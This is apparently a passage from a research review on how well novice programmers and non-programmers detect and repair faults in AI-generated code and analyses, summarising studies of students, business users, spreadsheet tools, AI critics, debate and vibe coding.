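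More experienced people also accept too much faulty code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers with a range of experience to judge AI-written assertions, which here are lines of code stating what should be true of a function's output. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. The tendency also appears without AI. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites older research on spreadsheets, in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

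Inert knowledge has the least direct support in Zi and colleagues' data. In 25 of the 120 tasks where students got at least one part wrong, they blamed carelessness, so they presumably had the knowledge they needed. But they said this after seeing the right answer, when it is easy to call a mistake careless, and some of these mistakes may have been ordinary slips. Nobody first gave the students a smaller hint, such as asking what a particular line did, to see how much they could work out by themselves.

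### Repairing faults after a test has failed

Pădurean and colleagues studied 917 students in a first course in C programming. The students had a week for a take-home assignment with five tasks and earned credit if they solved at least two. In each task, they described a problem, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, to an AI assistant, which wrote the code. Software then ran the code on hidden tests.

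If the code failed, the student saw it unchanged, with the failed tests. If it passed, the software prompted the same AI model for up to five faulty versions and showed the student the first one that ran but failed a test. Most of these planted faults were tiny. One increased the count by 2 for each negative number, and another returned a list position that was one too high. The students had a warning that the assistant was likely to make mistakes, but nothing on the screen distinguished planted faults from those that arose from their own prompts. They could edit the code or write another prompt.

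The table shows what they did after the first reply in a task, if it was faulty.

| | Planted fault | Fault from the student's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Wrote another prompt first | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Success after editing | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Success after another prompt | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Success overall | 89.9% | 51.2% |

Editing counted as a success if the student got the program to pass the tests before sending another prompt. Students could run the program as often as they liked, but needed only about 1.5 runs on average for planted faults. A new prompt counted as a success if the assistant's next program passed the tests as written, before the software planted another fault in it.

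That second rule makes the 87.7% almost useless as a measure of repair. A student saw a planted fault only if their previous prompt had produced correct code, so sending much the same request again would usually work. The 92.2% for editing is more informative, but it covers only students who chose to edit, who may have been the ones who could see what was wrong. Multiplying it by the share who edited first gives a more cautious figure of about 62%, which is the share of planted-fault cases in which the student first tried to repair the code by hand and succeeded.

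Pădurean and colleagues point out that the comparison between 89.9% and 51.2% isn't causal. The software planted faults only in code that already worked, so the students who saw them had described the task well enough, and their program was usually a few characters away from being correct. The typical edit changed 4 characters for a planted fault and 24 for a fault from the student's prompt. The tasks also differed. In the hardest, which involved adding binary numbers, 93% of first replies already failed before any fault was planted, and only 4% contained a planted fault. The gap in success also appeared within each of the other four tasks, so the mix of tasks can't explain all of it. But even within a task, students with better prompts saw more planted faults, and they may also have been better at repairing code.

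Faults that arise from a prompt often need a different kind of repair. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) studied more than 900 students in the same course a year earlier, when the software planted no faults and students couldn't edit the code. The most common mistakes in their prompts involved leaving out important details. When the code failed, students focused more on making the prompt clearer than on tracing the code or examining the tests. This was sensible if the prompt was the problem, but it also means that a beginner can get a working program after several failures without ever finding out what was wrong with the code.

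Repairing a planted fault may not take much understanding either. Suppose a program should count the negative numbers in the list -3, 5, -1 but returns 4 instead of 2. A student who sees that the count is doubled will look for the cause and easily notice `count += 2`. A student could even find the repair by changing one number at a time and rerunning the program. However, only about half of the students agreed that the faults were easy to locate and fix.

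A failing test probably helps less when a program is longer. In *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging* (2023), Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly watched three first-year students debug Python programs that ranged from a simple loop to several functions with several faults. Although the students had tests that demonstrated the faults, Whalley and colleagues observed that they lacked precision, failed to follow ideas through, and could not compensate for "non-existent or fragile knowledge". Three students are too few to show how common these problems are, and the quoted phrase covers both absent and fragile knowledge, which call for different remedies.

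### Finding a fault and repairing it

The difference between 32.5% and 92.2% can't be put down to the failing test alone, because the two experiments also used different languages, different kinds of code and different tasks (predicting three outputs versus making a program pass). An older study allows a closer comparison. In *Decoding Logic Errors*, MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023) showed three short C functions to 964 students in a first-year course. The functions found the largest number in a list, counted the zeros, and averaged the negative numbers, so they resembled the easier tasks in Auckland. Some contained a small fault, such as a loop that went past the end of the list or a wrong operator (a symbol such as `+` or `<`). The students had to say what each function was for and then list any errors, and were warned that there might be none.

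Students identified the fault in 34.5% of the faulty functions, ranging from 28% to 46% depending on the function and the fault. A student who flagged a faulty function for the wrong reason scored nothing, so these figures aren't quite hit rates.

MacNeil and colleagues counted 92.8% of answers about correct functions as right, but they treated a blank answer as "no errors", and about two-thirds of the answers were blank. Without the blanks, the figure falls to about 76%. Some students who left the answer blank had presumably read the function and found nothing wrong, but others may have skipped the question.

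| | Zi and colleagues | MacNeil and colleagues | Pădurean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | C | C |
| AI-written code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Warning of possible faults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failing test | No | No | Yes |
| The student's job | Predict the output | List any errors | Make the program pass |
| Incentive | $40, whatever the answers | Part of a course lab | Credit for solving two tasks |
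| Success | 32.5% of all programs | 34.5% of faulty programs | 92.2% of first responses that edited a planted fault |

The two C studies suggest that many beginners can repair a kind of fault they often fail to find. A failing test wouldn't have helped so many of the Auckland students if they had lacked the knowledge to follow a short loop. So if the two groups knew about the same amount of C, a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason MacNeil and colleagues' students missed similar faults. Automation bias is also a poor explanation, because nothing in their question suggested that a machine had written the code.

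Inert knowledge fits this pattern well. A student may know that a list of five numbers has no sixth, but not think of it while reading a loop that looks normal. Low effort also fits, especially with so many blank answers. The students in Auckland needed a working program to get credit and could see from a failing test that they weren't finished, while MacNeil and colleagues' students could write nothing and move on.

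A failing test also reveals more than a weak hint would, because it often shows what kind of mistake to look for. Some students may have learnt from the test that a loop can run past the end of a list, rather than already knowing it. The contrast between finding and repairing faults is therefore decent evidence that beginners have useful knowledge they don't apply when they read code unaided, but weak evidence for inert knowledge in the stricter sense, where the person is willing to look for a fault and knows what the program should do.

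None of this applies easily to Zi and colleagues' students. Many of them encountered notation they said they had never seen, and a failing test wouldn't have helped them understand it. The test might still have helped them repair the program by trial and error, or explain to the AI what was wrong.

Researchers could use the Auckland software to test the explanations more directly. It could hide the test results from half of the students, chosen at random, and ask everyone whether the code was correct before letting them repair it. It would also have to leave some programs correct, since almost every program the students saw was faulty and a student could do well by assuming that all of them were. Students who missed a fault could then answer a neutral question about what the code did before seeing the failed test. Those who then found the fault probably had inert knowledge, while those who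 needed the test might have lacked either knowledge or motivation.

### Which results depend on the AI model

Both experiments used older models. Zi and colleagues used Code Llama, which was among the strongest publicly available code-writing models when they designed the experiment in June 2024. Pădurean and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. No study seems to have repeated either experiment with a model from 2026.

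How often an AI makes mistakes depends heavily on the model, but neither experiment was designed to measure that. Zi and colleagues chose equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, and Pădurean and colleagues used software to plant faults in working programs. Whether a beginner can follow a given piece of code, or repair a given mistake in it, doesn't depend on how rare such mistakes have become.

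The results for faults that came from students' prompts are more likely to be out of date. Nearly half of the first replies in Auckland failed because of the prompt. A stronger model might guess many of the details that students leave out, and the remaining failures would probably be harder to fix. Students' success rate after such a failure could then be lower than 51.2%, even if they did better overall.

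Unfamiliar code is still a problem with newer models. Lepp and Kaimre (2026), in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, gave five AI assistants, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Of the 30 programs the assistants wrote, 28 scored at least 15 points out of 16, while students averaged 14.6 on one test and 13.4 on the other. But on the second test, all five assistants sorted lists with a technique that wasn't in the course's core materials, and several used other instructions the course hadn't taught. Lepp and Kaimre pasted in the tests with no other prompt, so the assistants might have written simpler code on request.

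Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment made similar complaints, though most were better trained than Zi and colleagues' students. Eight, mostly the less experienced ones, said the AI's code clashed with what they had expected, for instance because it used functions they didn't know or was too complex. Such complaints aren't always reliable. One participant said human-written code was usually easier to understand, but the example they gave was the program they hadn't seen before, which an AI had also written.

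Newer models may also leave different faults for a reviewer to find. The two programs that scored nothing in Lepp and Kaimre's study had a wrongly written quotation mark and a missing line at the top. Both mistakes stopped the program from running, so nobody could overlook them. Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. The first test required programs to specify the file encoding, which determines how a computer reads the letters in a file, but ChatGPT's programs never did. On some computers, such a program would work until a name contained an õ. A beginner who can repair `count += 2` after a failed test would get no such warning here unless a test included that letter.

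## Non-programmers checking an explanation of the code

Non-programmers can't find a fault by reading the code, so AI assistants often describe their code in ordinary language, and many people read only the description. Of the 26 marketing and sales professionals Virk and Liu asked, 18 used tools such as ChatGPT to analyse data daily or weekly. Such tools often answer by writing and running a program that the user never opens.

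An explanation of the code lets people use what they know about their own work. A marketer who can't tell whether a line of Python is right can often tell whether a plan to raise sales makes sense. If the marketer misses a fault that this knowledge could have revealed, the knowledge may have been inert.

### What an explanation can't reveal

An explanation can't help a non-programmer find an error if it leaves out what the code does wrong. Suppose a café owner who has never programmed asks for the week's total takings, and the AI writes `total = sum(sales[0:6])`, which leaves out Sunday. If the AI says the line "adds up the week's takings", the owner will see nothing wrong, because that is what they asked for. An owner whose café opens every day would notice the mistake if the explanation were "adds up the first six figures in the list".

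An accurate description may not be enough either. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that works out people's initials. According to its description, the program joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names, so Christopher Michael Fleming becomes CMF. But it returns a blank for William Smith, who has no middle name. Thinking of people without middle names takes no training, but to foresee the blank from the description, a reader also has to know that one missing value can make the whole result blank, which people mostly learn by programming.

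Virk and Liu tested explanations that were better than those most users get. They checked each one by hand, corrected it where it didn't match the code, and excluded errors that exist only in the code. Participants therefore had to judge only the approach the explanation described. Someone working alone with an AI has nobody to check that the explanation matches the code.

### Two surveys of business professionals

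Virk and Liu's first survey had 10 participants, who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month. All had a degree, and none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. Each judged eight analyses that an AI had produced from the same 27 weeks of data about a made-up TV company. They first restated the AI's method in their own words, which made it hard to skip reading the analysis, and then listed any shortcomings. The warning about mistakes appeared with every analysis, and the best performers received a bonus worth 75% of the basic payment.

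Every analysis had at least one flaw that Virk and Liu had identified themselves. The table gives five of them.

| Request to the AI | A flaw in its answer | Knowledge that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model that predicts sales | Gives the model's error as a number that is hard to interpret | Statistics or general critical thinking |
| Adjust marketing and prices to maximise sales | Adjusts a competitor's online advertising too | Marketing |
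| Estimate the gain from a price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Statistics or general critical thinking |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing |
| Work out how discounts affect sales | Assumes that each extra discount helps as much as the last | Statistics or marketing |

Participants reported 79 flaws, or about one per person per analysis. About 72% of these involved technical content, so people without training in data science can make valid technical criticisms. But they didn't find any flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and all ten participants missed some of the serious ones.

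The AI reported a "mean squared error" of about 134 million. Its square root, roughly 11,600, is a rough guide to how far the predictions typically miss, but it means little until someone compares it with the company's usual weekly sales. A marketer thinking critically could ask for that comparison without knowing the term. One chief marketing officer objected that there was no data to support the results and "we're just supposed to trust" them. A marketing associate who read the same analysis thought comparing two models was productive and found no obvious deficiencies.

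Some of the flaws are more debatable than returning "dog, cat". When the AI maximised sales, it considered only spending levels and prices that the company had already tried. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy, and they ask why nobody noticed. But the request was for "reasonable ranges", and a model's predictions are unreliable outside the range of its data. Some participants may have noticed the restriction and approved of it.

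The survey also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because participants never saw a sound analysis. Some of their criticisms were mistaken, though. A real estate manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its model than for building it, which would usually make the model worse. This may be misplaced knowledge, since more testing is better in most jobs, or the manager may not have known what the terms meant.

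Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. A reader can object to a statement that the AI tested a single price, but if the explanation leaves out holidays, the reader has to think of them unprompted.

Virk and Liu suspected that participants missed the AI's decisions because they were hard to spot in paragraphs of text, or because participants couldn't imagine a different decision. So in a second survey, with 18 new participants, they split each explanation into clearly separated steps. Every participant judged four analyses in this form and four in which each step also came with two alternatives. For example, where the AI had used mean squared error, one alternative was a measure that runs from 0 to 100%.

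The single tested price was the only flaw that the steps alone clearly helped people find.

| Form of the explanation | People who noticed that the AI tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Steps | 8 of 9 |
| Steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

These numbers are too small to establish that steps help or that alternatives cancel the benefit. If the alternatives made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as wide as 8 against 4 in about 13% of such comparisons. The corresponding figure for steps against paragraphs is about 14%. Virk and Liu also compared many flaws, which makes one large gap less surprising. The second survey used newly written AI answers, so the steps weren't the only change from the first.

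The alternatives had mixed effects. In three analyses, including the one with the hard-to-interpret number, people found more flaws when they saw no alternatives. The 0 to 100% measure was a direct clue to that problem, but someone who doesn't know either measure has little basis for choosing between them. In four other analyses, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives.

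### Is the missed seasonal effect inert knowledge?

Most participants in the first survey missed the seasonal effect of holidays. All participants used marketing data at least once a month, so most of those who missed it probably had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, which could have happened in several ways. Automation bias is a less likely explanation than usual, because every analysis came with a warning.

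The explanation may have drawn their attention away from holidays. A reader following an account of correlations tends to ask whether the correlations make sense, not what else could raise sales in a particular week. This is similar to Virk and Liu's interpretation, and to what happened to Erin when the teacher brought up the word "pressure". If so, holidays never came to mind, and the participants' knowledge about them was inert in the strict sense. That could happen even to a marketer who plans confidently around holidays at work.

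Participants who thought of holidays may have had a good reason not to report the omission. Virk and Liu describe holidays as a factor outside the dataset, and a participant may have understood the task as explaining the peaks with the available data. That would be a disagreement about the specification, which a hint about holidays would not change.

Low effort is harder to rule out. Participants had to read eight technical analyses for $8, with no guarantee of a bonus. They reported about one flaw per analysis on average, as would be expected if they wrote down the first problem they saw and moved on. In the second survey, some participants recognised good alternatives much better than others, but this was unrelated to how long they spent on a task. That is slight evidence against low effort, but a slow reader may be confused rather than thorough.

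In the second survey, the analysis of sales peaks was among the four in which people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The alternatives didn't point to those flaws but seem to have prompted people to think of them, as a weak hint should do with inert knowledge. But Virk and Liu give only the total number of flaws for that analysis, so the extra ones may not have concerned holidays. The list of alternatives may also have encouraged people who were making little effort, by implying that more criticism was welcome.

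Inert knowledge therefore best explains the results of a participant who understood the task and was trying to find flaws. Without a hint test, though, nobody knows how many of the ten participants fit that description.

### Breaking a program into steps

An aid for reviewers can remind them of things they have learned, make up for gaps in their knowledge, or lead them to rely on an AI that may be wrong. Many aids do more than one of these. Spreadsheets were an early place to try such aids, because spreadsheet users often write formulas without thinking of themselves as programmers. *Co-audit* (2023) describes tools meant to let people check AI-written calculations without looking at the code.

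ColDeco, the tool that Ferdowsi and colleagues built, described a calculation in plain language and could split it into extra "helper" columns that showed the intermediate results. It also grouped rows by how the program treated them and displayed one example from each group. In the program for initials, people without a middle name formed their own group, with a blank where their initials should have been. Users could therefore see the effect of a missing value without the programming knowledge needed to predict it. They still had to know that William Smith's initials are WS to recognize the blank as an error.

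The helper columns were less useful in practice. Twenty-four spreadsheet users each judged four AI-written programs, two with helper columns and two without, and had at most seven minutes for each. One faulty program was meant to mark popular TV shows using several conditions. Of the 12 people who had helper columns, 2 reached the right verdict, 6 reached the wrong one and 4 ran out of time. Without helper columns, 7 were right, 3 were wrong and 2 ran out of time. The difference in wrong verdicts wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the columns helped. Users had to split the calculation four times to reach the part that mattered, and Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect this overwhelmed them.

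Participants nevertheless gave the helper columns an average of about 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, so liking an aid is poor evidence that it works. Most participants were also at least moderately experienced programmers. Non-programmers might gain more from the columns because they have no other way to follow the calculation, or they might find them even more confusing.

Later tools involved the user while the AI was still building the spreadsheet. Participants in the *TableTalk* (2025) user study did very little testing, and evaluators later found errors in the formulas. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues tried to make checking part of the process. Their assistant, PISTA, stopped at each important change and showed the formula, the cells it affected and the reason for it. It also suggested questions to ask and changes to consider.

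Sixteen people with Excel experience, mostly graduate students, completed one financial task with PISTA and another with a plain version of the same assistant. They met 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. They discovered an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but the first count includes problems that PISTA had pointed out. The clearest gain was in understanding, as participants' explanations of what the AI had done covered more of its steps and reasons after they used PISTA.

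The steps seem to have helped some participants recall what they knew. Several already had their own approach to the task in mind, so they found it easier to notice where the AI departed from it. A non-programmer without an approach in mind would have nothing to compare the steps with. They would have to get the missing knowledge from the explanation attached to each step, which comes from the same AI that wrote the formula.

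One participant also trusted PISTA more because they could inspect each step, and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Participants still left almost half of the requirements unmet, which suggests that the steps had not exposed enough of the mistakes to justify less thorough checking.

### Asking questions before the AI starts

Another approach is to ask people about their requirements before the program exists. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. An AI divides the project into a tree of topics, such as the site's main functions and its appearance. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also say they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the AI summarises the user's preferences and revises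 the remaining questions. At the end, it writes a full requirements document.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 projects, each with a target document based on a real website. They split each target into separate requirements and had another AI judge what share of them the new document met.

| AI that wrote the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
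| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 54% over ordinary conversation with Gemini. However, ordinary conversation with Gemini did worse than asking no questions. Compared with asking no questions, the gain is 19% with Gemini and under 4% with Claude. These figures measure how well a document matches what somebody wanted, not whether anybody found a fault in a program.

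The users in this test were also simulated. An AI model played the non-expert and answered according to the target document, so it couldn't forget a requirement the way the farmer with the rain gauge might forget the frozen days. The results show that asking for small decisions is a good way to extract requirements from someone who has them all available, but not that the questions remind people of requirements they would have overlooked.

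One real non-expert tried the method on 10 projects, and the documents came closer to the target as this person answered more questions. In the project for monitoring a website's speed, the AI asked how sensitive the alerts should be, how to define "slow", and which regions to cover. The user accepted the AI's recommendations for the first two and chose global coverage for the third. Knowing where one's customers live takes no programming knowledge, but deciding how to measure slowness does, so the user left that decision to the AI. This example suggests that guided questions can make up for knowledge the user lacks, but the user can't check the recommendations they accept.

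*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how real people respond to such questions. In the study, 24 spreadsheet users each completed two similar personal tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film. They did one with an Excel assistant that asked questions and proposed a plan before doing anything, and the other with an assistant that started work immediately.

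Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and those answers contained 37% of the new requirements they mentioned. But they mentioned an average of 6.5 new requirements with the assistant that asked questions and 6.4 with the one that started immediately. With the latter, they mentioned many of their requirements after seeing the first version of the spreadsheet. So on these tasks, the questions mostly led people to mention requirements earlier. People also gave more detail about each requirement when asked questions, but the finished spreadsheets differed little.

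Questions may still revive inert knowledge. People making a budget can see that a category is missing and add it, but the farmer who gets an average of 2 millimetres sees nothing wrong. A question such as "Does the gauge ever record something other than rain?" should be most useful when the first version looks fine. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this, because their tasks had no right answers.

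A proposed plan also has to be read critically, like any other explanation. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw. Some plans may have needed no change, especially after the questions, but accepting a plan isn't evidence that somebody checked it.

### AI critics

A critic is an AI that looks for problems in another AI's work. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI researchers trained to write comments on faulty code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared it with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs planted in the programs than the reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

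Reviewers achieved this partly by rejecting some of the critic's comments. A non-programmer can't easily do that, because deciding whether a reported bug is real takes the knowledge the critic was supposed to replace. They can accept every comment, which may lead the AI to "repair" correct code, or they can ask another AI. Either way, the outcome depends on which AI is right. A critic based on a current model should be far better than CriticGPT, so relying on it is more reasonable, but it doesn't improve the user's own ability to judge.

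A second AI may miss the same faults as the first. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines how the faulty code that AI reviewers accept tends to contain particular kinds of bug. If the first AI often introduces those kinds of bug, the second AI's approval is less reliable than its overall accuracy suggests.

A critic can also help by raising issues that the user can judge. A café owner who can't read Python can't use the comment "The slice excludes index 6", but can answer "This total covers six days; how many days are you open?" The second comment supplies the programming knowledge the owner lacks, so the owner has to trust that the total covers six days. That specific claim is much easier to check than a general verdict that the program is correct.

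In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested comments of roughly this kind. They asked 24 spreadsheet users to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening, with an AI suggesting what to take into account. Half also saw a short AI-written criticism of each suggestion's limitations or risks. Participants' think-aloud remarks and interviews contained signs that the criticisms made people reflect, but the two groups' overall scores for reflection and trust didn't differ significantly.

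However, people who saw the criticisms agreed less that they had considered whether the AI's suggestion could be wrong, averaging 3.08 out of 5 against 4.08 for the others. They may have relied on the criticisms instead of questioning the suggestion themselves. This is weak evidence, because the two questionnaires on reflection had 30 questions in total, and one or two differences of this size would be expected by chance. Drosos and colleagues found three, all towards less reflection among people who saw the criticisms.

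Showing people two opposing arguments may reduce the risk that they simply follow one AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. After two copies of an AI argued for opposite answers, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

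The single adviser had instructions to defend the wrong answer half of the time, so following it blindly would give 50% accuracy. An ordinary critic, by contrast, tries to be right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate, but those advisers also had to argue for wrong answers half of the time. The results are a reason to be wary of trusting a persuasive AI that is wrong, but they provide little evidence about how often a good critic would mislead anyone.

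Debate can also make people too cautious. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on an AI when they saw its full answer, and contrasting two answers seemed to reduce this. But when the AI was right, contrasting two answers didn't make people significantly more accurate than working alone, while most other kinds of help did.

None of these debates was about code. How well the method transfers to code probably depends on what the two AIs disagree about. A café owner can follow an argument over whether a weekly total should include Sunday. But if the argument is about what Python does with a missing value, the owner may have no better option than to side with the AI that sounds more confident.

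## Checking a program by running it

A person who can't read code can still run a program and see what it does. Many people now build software this way. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding", which here means prompting an AI to make software and judging the result by its behaviour, without reading the code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) cites a claim by the chief executive of Replit, a platform for building apps with AI, that 75% of its users never write a line of code.

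There is a strong case that non-experts don't need to know any code to find faults. Any fault that matters must affect something the program does. Reading the code is only a way to predict what the program will do, and often a poor one, since students in Zi and colleagues' study got fewer than half of their predictions right. Running the program shows what it does directly. The user then only has to know what should have happened, and the person who asked for the program may know that better than any programmer. Behaviour can also be far easier to judge than to produce. For example, anyone can see that a button does nothing, even if they couldn't program one.

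Experienced developers sometimes rely on a program's behaviour too. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 of them work with AI agents. Nine were working within their own expertise and carefully reviewed every change. Three were working on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, but closely watched the AI's decisions and what the program did. Even these three used some programming knowledge. Two stopped the AI from installing extra software, and the third used a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs.

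A user who runs a program can still miss a fault, because they may never try an input that triggers it or may not be looking where the program goes wrong.

### Faults that don't show

Suppose a café owner asks for a program that takes 10% off any order of $20 or more, and the AI writes:

```
if total > 20:
    total = total * 0.9
```

An order of exactly $20 wrongly gets no discount; the condition should be `total >= 20`. Of the 10,000 possible totals from one cent to $100, only this one exposes the fault, so an owner who tried 100 totals at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. An owner who wonders what happens at exactly $20 will find it on the first try. Some customer will probably spend exactly $20 before long, but may not notice the missing $2 discount.

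Other faults affect something that isn't on the screen. A booking app might display a new booking but store it only until the browser closes. The owner can discover this without knowing how to code, by closing the browser and reopening the app, but they have to think to try it.

Security is harder to check by running a program. A yoga teacher who logs in to a new booking app and sees a list of clients has learnt that the app works for her. To find out whether strangers can see the list, she has to do what a stranger might do, such as opening the list's web address without logging in, which ordinary use of the app never involves. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) mentions vibe-coded applications that lacked authentication, which establishes who a user is, and authorization, which limits what that user may do. An app without them can still work perfectly for its owner.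 However many times she logs in successfully, she has barely tested whether the list is private, because it must stay private whatever a stranger tries.

### Building apps without seeing the code

Thorgeirsson and colleagues also tested who does well at vibe coding. They recruited 100 students in Zurich, all of whom had completed an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming. In a 105-minute session, each student took several tests and tried to build three small web apps by prompting Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The students could see the app but never the code, and the platform blurred the text that scrolled past while the AI was working.

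For each task, students could try out a sample app, which they then had to copy or extend. Two of the apps had everyday purposes, such as planning meals. The third had no obvious purpose and deliberately obscure labels, so students had to describe it feature by feature. One of the researchers graded the finished apps without knowing who had made them. The researchers also preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, which makes it harder to report only the results that look good.

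Computer science achievement and writing skill both predicted the score. Achievement was measured with a 12-question test that included tracing and completing code, and writing skill with an essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert.

| | Correlation with app score (r) | After controlling for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science achievement | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing skill | 0.29 | 0.19 |

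The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average. A correlation (r) of 0.39 means that students one standard deviation above average in computer science scored 0.39 standard deviations above average on the apps. App scores averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so these students would average about 52%. Computer science and writing together accounted for 21% of the variation in app scores, so most of it came from other factors.

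General reasoning ability might explain these correlations, since it could help people with computer science, essays and apps. The second column of the table controls for reasoning, as measured by a short test. The correlation with computer science remained statistically significant, but the one with writing narrowly did not. Writing may still matter, since the plausible range for its correlation ran from about zero to 0.39. The reasoning test was fairly imprecise, so controlling for it removes only part of the influence of reasoning, and the remaining correlations may be somewhat too high.

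The result for computer science suggests that programming knowledge can help people even if they never see the code. It may have helped these students split the task into parts, describe those parts precisely, or anticipate what could go wrong. Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the advantage, because students who were better at computer science didn't use AI more often. But the study can't show that learning computer science caused the better scores.

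It also can't show whether the knowledge helped with prompting or with checking, because the score reflects only the finished app. Suppose two students each finish with eight of ten features working. One got all eight from a good first prompt and never noticed that two were missing. The other got three from a poor prompt, noticed the problems and had the AI fix five more. They get the same score, although the second is much better at checking.

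An expert's ratings of the students' prompts correlated at 0.48 with the app scores, which suggests that prompting mattered. But the expert rated all the prompts for each task together, including requests for corrections, which students could write only after noticing a problem. A cleaner test of checking would give every student the same faulty copy of the sample app and ask them to list the differences.

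The students also had an unusual advantage, because the sample app showed them what every feature should do. Someone building a new app has no such example to compare it with. A small banner told the students which features they hadn't yet tried, and they had tried them all before 297 of the 300 submissions. Given this help, an average score of 45% looks low, although several students ran out of time when they were close to a correct solution, and a current AI model would probably get more features right at the first attempt. All the students had taken a computing course, so the study doesn't show how a non-programmer would have done.

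### From a silent fault to a repair

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people did after an AI gave them a program with a silent fault. All 36 participants knew at least basic Python and could see and edit the code. Six described themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

Each participant completed six short Python tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent fault, and one with a fault that made a compulsory test fail. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions and that a faulty program could pass it. They could run the program on their own inputs, read the code, or question the agent. The researchers obtained usable results for 71 cases of silent faults.

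| Stage reached | Cases | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received a program with a silent fault | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 | 6 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 25 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | 5 |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 |

Two of the 25 cases lost at the third stage were still repaired by a less targeted route, bringing the total number of repairs to 28. By far the largest loss came when participants had to decide what to check. Once they had checked something relevant, 86% to 88% of cases passed each later stage. For 34 of the 43 faults that nobody repaired, participants never obtained evidence that revealed the fault.

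In one task, the program was supposed to calculate what a member owed from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. It ignored refunds, so only a test that included a refund could reveal the fault. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal it. A test with a cancelled charge checked a real requirement but didn't reveal the fault either, because the program handled cancelled charges correctly. Someone who knew no Python could have thought of testing a $30 charge followed by a $30 refund. That would have exposed the fault, because the member should owe nothing and the program would report $30.

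Participants repaired 75% of the silent faults in this task but only 8% in the hardest one, so the overall rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Programming experience also seemed to help. Beginners repaired 16.7% of their silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although there were only six beginners. Non-programmers could do worse still, because they can't find faults by reading the code. But someone checking a program for their own business might think of better tests than these participants, who knew the task only from a written brief.

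Participants repaired 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checking in 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of cases with revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which they recognised the fault rose from 31% to 54%. After the researchers accounted for differences between tasks, only the gains in recognition and repair were statistically significant.

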